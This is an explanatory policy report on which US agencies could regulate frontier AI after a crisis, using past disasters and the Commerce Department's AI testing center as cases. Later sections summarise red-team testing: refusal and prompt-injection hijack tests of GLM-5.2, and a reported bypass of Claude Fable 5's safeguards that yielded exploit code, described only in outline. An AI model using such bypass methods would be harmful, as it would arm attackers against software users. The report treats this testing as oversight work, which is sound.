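# Which United States agencies could take control of frontier AI after a major incident

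## What counts as authority over frontier AI, and which agencies gained power after past disasters?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No US federal agency has a general duty to license and inspect these models, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has for reactors. Several parts of the government have some related authority or could claim it. The Commerce Department writes technical standards and controls exports. The Defense Department buys AI and includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security defends civilian networks. A president can also open an office in the White House. After a serious AI incident, one of these would probably gain new power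 over the companies, but nobody has decided which one.

The federal government reorganized after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Each time, some agencies gained power and others lost duties, staff or their names.

### Frontier AI, shocks and authority

"Frontier" is a relative term. A model that leads the field today falls behind within a year or two, so the set of frontier models changes constantly, while the set of companies that build them changes slowly. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 oil spill, also collected royalties from about 2,100 companies, according to *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* (Hogue, 2010), a report from the Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress. An agency overseeing frontier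 AI would deal with only a handful of companies, so it could manage with fewer inspectors, but it would have to compete with those companies to hire them.

A shock is an AI incident, or a credible near miss, serious enough to change what the government is willing to do. The definition uses political effect because damage is a poor measure of it. For example, Hogue lists both a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and Three Mile Island among the serious nuclear accidents and near-accidents under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but credits only Three Mile Island with substantial changes in law and administration. Since this makes "shocks change governments" true by definition, the statement can't help estimate how likely change is. It also leaves open who gains power when change happens.

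Authority has four parts: a legal mandate, the power to compel companies, the staff and money to use that power, and someone outside the agency who can overrule its use.

A mandate is the legal assignment of the job to an agency. Congress can assign it by statute, or a department head can delegate powers that Congress gave to the department. The choice affects how long the mandate lasts, because a later Secretary can replace one that rests on a Secretary's order.

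The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011) gave a new safety bureau for offshore drilling the authority to inspect, investigate, summon witnesses, demand evidence, levy penalties, and cancel or suspend activities. A reasonable way to judge how far an agency could compel an AI company is to check which of these powers it can already use on a model developer.

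An agency with legal powers still needs people to carry them out. *Oil and Gas Management* (2012) is an audit of the same offshore program by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. It found that inspectors routinely identified violations on rigs and platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. But the department's database had no correction date for about half of those violations, so the department could not tell in real time whether companies had fixed them.

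Outside review is the part that agencies have the least reason to ask for. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can assume emergency powers alone, but the U.S. Code requires the chairman to notify the other commissioners and the responsible committees of Congress within one day, explain the circumstances, and then report to the committees at least weekly. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the people who could object a chance to do so during the emergency.

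### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was responsible for the plant's safety. Congress had created the NRC in 1974 by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated commercial nuclear power since 1954.

Responsibility for the people living around the plant was more scattered. *Emergency Preparedness Around Nuclear Facilities*, a review from soon after the accident, names three federal agencies that had shared the main duty for civil emergencies since 1973, while the NRC helped states and localities plan for emergencies near reactors. A merger of the three was already under way before the accident, which would give the merged agency a new job. President Jimmy Carter had proposed a single Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)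 in 1978, and Congress had consented. According to Hogue, the new agency drew its programs from the Commerce, Defense, and Housing and Urban Development departments, among other places. The first of the two executive orders that assembled it appeared in the Federal Register on 3 April 1979, six days after the accident.

Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 and recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the five-commissioner structure. In his response on 7 December 1979, a little over eight months after the accident, he said he would appoint a new NRC chairman from outside the agency and set up an independent committee to track progress on safety. He transferred the lead for all emergency activity outside the plants to FEMA and gave the agency until June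 1980 to review the emergency plans of every state with an operating reactor. He also told the NRC to speed up its program to place a resident federal inspector at every reactor site.

Little of this needed a new law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected to carry out all but a few of the Kemeny recommendations under powers it already had. Changing the NRC's structure was harder, because a president cannot simply reorganize an independent commission by order. Under the law at the time, however, a president could send Congress a reorganization plan, which took effect unless either chamber voted it down. Congress let that power lapse in 1984. Carter sent his plan on 27 March 1980, one day short of a year after the accident.

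The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* left policy, rulemaking, and formal orders and adjudications to the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acting together. It gave the chairman nearly everything else, including command in an emergency, which the chairman could delegate to another commissioner. *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, his testimony to Congress, reported the commission's view that the plan would make its organization worse and cause friction and distrust. Ahearne, who was the chairman and whose office the plan would strengthen, also said he disagreed with some of the commission's positions.

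GAO took the other side in *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980*, calling the NRC's performance over its first five years complacent. It found that the commissioners had set no measurable goals and had never clearly defined their own role. Giving the chairman more power over daily operations, while the commission decided policy, addressed most of these problems. Carter (1980) made a concession in *Amendments to Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, which required the chairman to delegate staff appointments and day-to-day administration to an executive director.

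The plan moved powers between people who already worked at the NRC, without abolishing any statutory function. It is unclear how many staff and how much money moved to FEMA with the emergency duty. The NRC remained a large agency. By 2010, Hogue notes, it had nearly 4,000 staff and a budget of slightly more than $1 billion a year.

Power also went to a body that no president controlled, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear utilities founded in December 1979. The institute sends teams of experts to inspect plants and compare them with the best in the industry, but it has no legal power to close a reactor. Of the four parts of authority, it has staff, money and a mandate from its own members, but no statute.

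### The attacks of 11 September 2001

In September 2001, no federal department had domestic security as its main job. The Federal Aviation Administration wrote the rules for airport security, and airlines hired private contractors to screen passengers. The Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA and nominally led the other intelligence agencies. FEMA, still an independent agency, handled disasters. Hogue recounts that the Hart-Rudman Commission, a three-year review of national security led by two former senators, had already recommended a Cabinet-level National Homeland Security Agency on 15 February 2001, with FEMA as a main component.

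President George W. Bush first created a smaller body, the White House Office of Homeland Security, through Executive Order 13228 on 8 October 2001, 27 days after the attacks. Tom Ridge, who had been governor of Pennsylvania, led it. He could advise and coordinate, but he did not command the agencies or control their budgets. The Senate had not confirmed him, and in 2002 the White House declined to let him testify formally before Congress, arguing that he was a presidential adviser. The office had two of the four parts of authority, a mandate and a small staff.

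Congress acted on aviation security without waiting for the coordinator. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which Bush signed on 19 November 2001, created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) inside the Transportation Department and gave it a year to put federal screeners in the airports, which required hiring more than 50,000 people.

Bush at first resisted creating a Department of Homeland Security, but he proposed one in June 2002. His plan covered roughly 170,000 staff and $37 billion a year, nearly all of it from existing agencies. He signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November 2002, a little over fourteen months after the attacks, and most of the 22 agencies and offices, including the TSA and FEMA, moved into the department the following March. On 17 December 2004, after the 9/11 Commission had reported, Bush signed the law that created a Director of National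 Intelligence. The new director took over the job of leading the intelligence agencies from the head of the CIA, but the CIA and the NSA kept their existing places in the government.

FEMA's history after the 2002 act, which Hogue traces, shows the risk of judging a reorganization when it is signed into law. The act moved all of FEMA's parts into the new department but did not make them a distinct unit there. In January 2004 Ridge, by then Secretary of Homeland Security, used his own administrative powers to move some of FEMA's grant programs to another office. In 2005 his successor, Michael Chertoff, moved out most of the preparedness work and left FEMA with response and recovery. After Hurricane Katrina, some critics argued that FEMA had lost capability as functions and resources moved to other units, while others argued that the department's planning had focused too much on terrorism.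 Congress put most of the old agency back together in 2006 and gave it more autonomy inside the department.

An organization that Congress had designed around one kind of disaster responded poorly to another. An AI authority designed in the weeks after a cyberattack, for example, could likewise respond poorly to other kinds of incidents.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

A single federal agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in the Interior Department, oversaw offshore drilling. Interior Secretary James Watt had created it by his own order in 1982. It leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated the safety of their rigs and collected the royalties. According to Hogue, at the time of the spill it had about 1,719 staff and an annual budget of $348.3 million, and it was bringing in more than $13 billion a year. Investigators had complained for years about mismanagement and staff who were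 too close to the industry, and a bill to restructure the agency had been before the House since September 2009.

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, and the well leaked for 87 days. The Interior Department imposed a moratorium on some offshore drilling while it worked out reforms. On 19 May, 29 days after the explosion, Secretary Ken Salazar signed an order dividing the Minerals Management Service (MMS) into three agencies. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management would handle leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) would enforce the rules, and the Office of Natural Resources Revenue would collect revenue. Salazar said the three missions conflicted and one agency should not hold them all.

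His legal authority came from a 1950 reorganization plan, which had transferred the powers of Interior's component offices to the Secretary and let the Secretary delegate most of them. He acted without a vote in Congress or a presidential signature. The revenue office opened on 1 October 2010, and the other two started work on 1 October 2011, a little over seventeen months after the explosion. A transitional bureau operated in the interim under a new director, a former inspector general of the Justice Department.

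Salazar also wanted a statute, and told senators that an agency of such size and importance should not exist by fiat of a Secretary's order. The House passed a bill that would have abolished MMS and written three successors into law, but companion bills stalled in the Senate. *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs* (Hagerty, 2012) found that, by July 2012, Congress had funded the reorganization but enacted nothing else to support it. Without a statute, the new agencies also missed a form of outside review. The Secretary had appointed MMS's director himself, while the main bills would have required Senate confirmation for the heads of the new agencies.

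The administration then asked for more money, though Congress does not always grant such requests. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2012* proposed more than $500 million to restructure the transitional bureau and hire inspectors, engineers and scientists. For fiscal year 2013, BSEE (2012) announced a request of $222.2 million, 13 percent above the year before, and the administration sought another $164 million for the leasing bureau. The two requests total about $386 million, more than all of MMS had cost when it still collected royalties. A decade later, the Department of the Interior's *Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement* budget summary for 2023 listed an estimated 926 full-time posts at the safety bureau and a request of $261.2 million.

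It is hard to establish whether any of this made drilling safer. In 2012, GAO declined to judge the reorganization's effectiveness because it was so recent, but found that the department still struggled to rank risks and to hire and keep staff. The director of the transitional bureau had warned in his September 2010 plan that "multiplying organizations does not by itself solve problems" (quoted in Hogue).

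On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order putting leasing and safety back into one bureau, the Marine Minerals Administration, under the same 1950 plan that Salazar had used. Revenue collection stays separate. Leasing and safety had been apart for a little under fifteen years. Burgum argued in the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* that the root causes of the spill were mainly operational failures by companies, that the safety rules written since then stay in force, and that the two bureaus duplicated management and computer systems.

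The Department of the Interior used to argue otherwise. Its *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies*, testimony from the years of the split, said the president's commission on the spill had validated the reasoning for separation by finding that MMS had competing and sometimes conflicting missions. Even when a company causes a blowout, a less conflicted regulator might have prevented it, and Burgum's argument about root causes does not address that possibility. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reported that critics see the merger as a reversal of key reforms. Two days before the signing, senior Democrats in Congress had asked GAO to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight.

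### Five tendencies and their exceptions

Three cases cannot establish a rule about how governments respond to disasters. These three are famous partly because the government changed after them, so the sample leaves out accidents that changed nothing. The five tendencies could also easily be coincidences, since the same three cases both suggest and test them, and they cannot support percentage estimates. A small set of cases can still disprove a claim that the government *always* responds in a certain way, because one exception is enough.

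In 1979 and in 2010, a regulator with legal powers over the industry already existed, and the dispute was over how to restructure it. Frontier AI has no such regulator. In that respect it looks more like airport screening in 2001, which was subject to some federal rules but was not done by federal employees.

The idea that governments reorganize the responsible agency more often than they abolish it holds up fairly well for the NRC, the Federal Aviation Administration and MMS, if the test is whether the same people hold the same powers. That matters more to regulated companies than the agency's name. The NRC kept its job under a stronger chairman, even though the president's own commission had wanted to replace its five commissioners. The Federal Aviation Administration lost airport security but survived. MMS fits worst because Salazar abolished it, but its work stayed in the same department,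 and the director of the Bureau of Land Management, a sister agency, ran MMS for the first weeks after its head resigned. FEMA, by contrast, kept its name in 2003 but lost its independence.

New power also tends to go to agencies that already have staff and legal powers. Interior's offshore powers stayed within the department. FEMA got the off-site emergency role as it was absorbing the government's civil defense programs, and the Department of Homeland Security consisted almost entirely of existing agencies. The TSA is the main exception. Congress built it from almost nothing into an agency of tens of thousands of people within a year, which was possible because new screeners could be trained quickly. Testing a frontier model is a different kind of work, and a government short of people who can do it would have more reason than usual to rely on whoever already employs them. This inference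 rests on one exception, so it deserves only modest weight.

The separation of promotion from policing has the best intellectual pedigree of the five and, on these cases, the weakest record. Its classic instance is the breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission, which came five years *before* Three Mile Island. The idea was much older. By 1961 the staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy had described the strain on an agency that was "both the promoter and the regulator" of the same project. The same staff also set out why a split might be a mistake:

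- The safety staff would find it harder to consult the engineers who understood the reactors.
- Qualified people were scarce and might not want to work for an agency that developed nothing.
- An agency with only safety duties might come to disregard everything else.

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, as public doubts grew about whether a body tied to nuclear development could regulate it. The Three Mile Island accident still happened after the split, and GAO found the Nuclear Regulatory Commission complacent even though its only job was regulation.

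Deepwater Horizon is the only one of the three cases in which the government responded by separating the job of promoting an industry from the job of policing it, and half of that separation has since been undone. The response to 9/11 fits this pattern least. Congress combined missions by moving the Coast Guard, which also does search and rescue and enforces fishing law, into the new department, and it had to include clauses in the 2002 act forbidding the Secretary to reduce those other missions. A conflict between promoting an industry and policing it is therefore a strong argument in a hearing, but it does not reliably decide who gets the power. The Commerce Department, which promotes American business, would face this objection at once.

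On timing the pattern is clearer. Executive action usually comes before statute, sometimes by a long way.

| Shock | First executive change in who does what | First statute or plan before Congress that moved powers |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | Carter gives FEMA the off-site lead, 7 December 1979 (just over 8 months) | Reorganization plan for the NRC reaches Congress, 27 March 1980 (12 months) |
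| 9/11, 11 September 2001 | Office of Homeland Security, 8 October 2001 (27 days) | Aviation and Transportation Security Act, 19 November 2001 (69 days) |
| Deepwater Horizon, 20 April 2010 | Salazar's order dividing MMS, 19 May 2010 (29 days) | None by July 2012, apart from funding |

Airport screening is again an exception, because Congress legislated within ten weeks and no executive order had set up a screening agency first. Only Congress could provide the tens of thousands of new federal employees that screening needed and the money to pay them. Salazar needed neither new staff nor new money on the day he signed, since he was redistributing powers and people he already had. The first agency to act after an AI shock would then be whichever one can use powers it already has, which is a reason to look closely at old statutes written for other purposes.

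Faster reorganizations are less durable. The Homeland Security Act is still law, but Salazar's division of MMS lasted only until a Secretary with other priorities used the same power to reverse it. The opposition's recourse was to ask for an audit.

The last tendency is weak, because a White House coordinator preceded a new department in only one of these cases. Ridge's office came before the Department of Homeland Security, and he became the department's first Secretary. Deepwater Horizon fits worst, since the whole division of MMS took place inside one department, by order of its Secretary. After Three Mile Island, Carter set up a White House committee on nuclear safety, but its job was to advise him on progress, and no department grew out of it. The 2001 sequence is still relevant because the government recently took a similar first step with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House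 task force under the Director of National Intelligence, a post created because of 9/11.

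## Could the Commerce Department's AI testing center become the regulator?

The federal government's main unit for testing frontier AI is a small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. It has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. If new power tends to go to agencies that already employ the relevant experts, CAISSI should be an early candidate. It has testing agreements with five leading developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. But it can't order a company to do anything, and it has had no permanent director since July.

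### From safety institute to "super intelligence"

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its early work consisted of voluntary guidance and testing. NIST published the institute's draft guidelines and announced that the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested a model before its release. The institute announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024.

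In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the Commerce Department's complaint at the time that national security had served as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The center still had to test American models, but it also had to review foreign ones and represent the United States in international talks. By March 2026, its five focus areas included spreading AI through the US economy and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026). Only one, the secure deployment of American AI, is close to the institute's original work.

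The second renaming changed much less. Executive Order 14434 directed the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* describes Marine Corps guidance on the order, under which the new term covers the same technologies and existing rules still apply. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists CAISSI's duties as signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading *unclassified* evaluations, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

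The center's restriction to unclassified testing has become a serious limit. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up classified testing of AI models' cyber capabilities and assigned it to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that defends civilian networks.

### What the agreements give the center

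On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement covers Meta, which also builds frontier models.

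Testing before release begins when a company gives CAISI access to an unreleased model. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model could write an attack if it refuses to try. Specialists from other agencies can join through CAISI's Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. It draws on the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

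The results inform other agencies, and the developer can use them to improve its model. CAISI has no veto, so a developer can release a model despite unfavorable findings, or decline to submit it if it expects them.

The public now sees less of these results. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the June order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let the center publish again. In the letter, which appears in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praised the center's public comparisons of Chinese and American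 models. He pointed out that under the June order the NSA director decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers.

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published on 8 November, says that Congress asked more questions in August. It also says the center has stopped publishing its research, which is slightly too strong. NIST (2026) released an assessment of a Chinese model on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported instruction, and in the autumn it announced the center's practices for handling incidents during training. The halt seems to have mainly affected reports about American models, the ones a US regulator would be responsible for.

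### The GLM-5.2 assessment

CAISI's July report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is the best public evidence of what the center's staff can do. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The testers downloaded it and ran it on the center's own cloud servers. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that their setup worked, then compared GLM-5.2 with other models on nine tests of ability. They tested the American models without the outer layer of safeguards that the public versions have.

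| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
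| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in public software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition mathematics for high school students | 95.5 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.4 |

All the scores are percentages. To combine tests of different difficulty, the center used item response theory, a method from human exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

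p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 percent. The testers fitted these values to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks and rescaled them so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model with a 50 percent chance at a task would have about a 91 percent chance if it were 400 points stronger. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was roughly level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

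Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but the center measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the center's own software benchmark, which had not leaked into training data. Catching exaggerated claims like this is a large part of a government tester's job.

The testers also looked at how easily someone could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it while it worked as an agent with emails, calendars and documents.

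This testing is careful, but it covers only part of a regulator's job. Every model in the comparison scored 95 percent or more on the mathematics tests, so they no longer separate the leading models, and the center has to keep building new tests. When testing agents, testers have to examine every step the agent took, because a correct final answer can hide a serious mistake, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who co-wrote a paper on evaluating agents, told the Associated Press. Someone also has to go inside the company to establish how well it guards its systems or supervises its agents during training, because no test of a finished model can show that.

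### Legal basis, money and staff

No statute appears to establish CAISI. After Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, the center survived because the Commerce Department kept it. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for Congress to write the center into law as a permanent part of NIST, which suggests that Congress has not yet done so. Its current mandate comes from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who designated it as industry's main government contact for testing. A later Secretary could withdraw that designation as easily as one Interior Secretary split the offshore drilling agency and another merged it back together.

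CAISI can't inspect a company or suspend a release, and it has none of the other powers that Interior gave its offshore safety bureau. The Commerce Department has some power of this kind through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls.

The center receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* lists the same amount as the initial budget in March 2024. If that is right, the center's funding has stayed flat while the number of companies it tests has more than doubled. The offshore safety bureau's 2023 budget request was 26 times the center's annual budget.

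The Associated Press calls the center "tiny". A technical specialist might cost the government $300,000 a year, including salary, benefits and overhead. At that price, the center's $10 million budget would pay for about 33 people, with nothing left for computing. The real number could be a little higher if NIST or other agencies lend staff.

### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the center hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, as its director. He held the job for four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed once it realized where he had worked. Putting a company's former employee in charge of testing its models does raise a real conflict-of-interest concern. But most of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so a government that rules them all out will struggle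 to staff any regulator.

Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a department official described his appointment as interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while he looked for a permanent one. He was still doing both jobs in November.

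Control of the center has moved toward the White House. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information, a technology news site, on a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the center about six months earlier, and Budd had written to them in June. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

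Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, but the accounts are consistent enough to take seriously. Critics worry that political staff could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while others expect that being closer to the president would bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could easily happen. FEMA kept its name when it lost its independence in 2003, and CAISSI could likewise keep testing models while somebody else decides what to do about the results. As of late November, the July assessment of GLM-5.2 was still the newest item in the news section of the center's page.

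### Would the companies still cooperate with a regulator?

The best argument for CAISSI is that it already tests AI models. Its staff know the companies' engineers and have handled unreleased models, so they could start on a new test the week after a major incident, while a new agency was still hiring. It is also a civilian body, so it can publish its findings when the White House allows it and let outside researchers check its methods, which an intelligence agency can rarely do.

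OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, and Budd called its experts a trusted resource for American AI companies. The center also has some modest leverage without a statute. NIST has announced an agreement under which the center helps the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian agencies, evaluate AI models before the government adopts them. This gives companies that want federal customers a reason to cooperate.

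However, industry support is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies like a tester that helps them find flaws and can't punish them, which is partly why they give it versions of their models that lack safeguards. If the same office could block a release worth billions of dollars, their lawyers would want a say in what it received. CAISI would need the power to demand evidence from the day it became a regulator, because the goodwill it relies on now would start to run out.

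The companies may also come to need the center less. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside firms that check their safety practices. Logan Koepke, of the nonprofit Upturn, asked in the Associated Press story what role would be left for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit an outside firm's access or drop the firm, but today it can do the same to the center.

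CAISSI would also face the old objection to an agency that both promotes and polices an industry. Its duties include guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and securing US dominance of international standards. It would be awkward for one office to argue against foreign rules while enforcing American ones. Judging by the past disasters, the objection probably wouldn't stop CAISSI from becoming the regulator, but its rivals could use it against CAISSI.

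### What it would take to test every major release

If six American developers each release four major models a year and the center also tests six leading Chinese models, it would run 30 tests a year. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out 31 days after the model did, so a month per test is a reasonable guess. A month also roughly matches the June order, which asks companies to submit their models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. On average, two or three tests would be running at once, but releases tend to bunch together, so the estimate below allows for four teams. The team sizes and the cost of $300,000 per person are assumptions.

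| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Testing teams | 4 teams of 12 people | $14.4 million |
| Building new tests | 30 people | $9 million |
| Security, legal work and management | 22 people | $6.6 million |
| Computing and outside specialists | $1 million for each of 30 tests | $30 million |
| Total | 100 people | $60 million |

The center would therefore need about six times its present budget and at least three times the staff that budget could support. The total falls to $28 million with 20 lighter tests, 60 people and half the computing cost per test, and rises to $140 million with 40 tests, 200 people and twice the computing cost.

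The estimate allows $2 million per test, more than the center appears to have spent on past evaluations. If its 40 or so evaluations all took place between August 2024 and May 2026, it completed about 23 a year, at an average cost of no more than about $435,000 each. Some of the difference is a margin for error, but most of those evaluations were probably narrower than a regulator's would have to be, since a regulator must be able to defend its findings against a company that wants to overturn them.

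Congress could find $60 million without much trouble. Hiring would be harder, because staff would have to accept government pay for work that AI companies also want done, at an office whose last hire from one of those companies lasted four days. The $60 million would cover testing but not inspectors working inside the companies, as federal inspectors have done at reactors since Three Mile Island. Eight inspectors at each of six developers would add 48 people and about $14 million a year, bringing the total to $74 million, still a little less than the British government spends.

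## Can the Commerce Department order a model offline?

The Commerce Department can take a model offline in practice, but its legal right to do so is doubtful. In June 2026 it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models under export law, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally applies to goods such as advanced chips. Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The department lifted the ban after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

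### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

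Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic had refused, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

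Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported that every other model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, this bypass gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran those tests on its own product during a dispute, and the tests can't rule out a more dangerous bypass that nobody had found.

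The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a license to export either model to any destination or give it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

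A foreign person here is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the ban covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the ban also covered foreign persons inside the United States, such as a Canadian working in Chicago. The ban took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

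| Date | Commerce Department's position | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | No license needed | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | License needed for every foreign person and destination | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | License waived for Mythos 5 at listed organizations | Nobody | Listed US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Controls on both models withdrawn | The general public, from 1 July | Approved US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

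The partial return on 26 June also fixed a problem the first letter had created for Anthropic. Lutnick's new letter let the company's foreign employees, and those of the listed organizations, use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*).

### Who tested the fix, and what Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the method in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's measurement, the classifier blocks that method more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also wrote that researchers from the department's AI testing center had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

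That account of the center's verdict comes from the company whose product it tested. If the government's testers did think the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the case for the emergency ban was weaker than the administration suggested.

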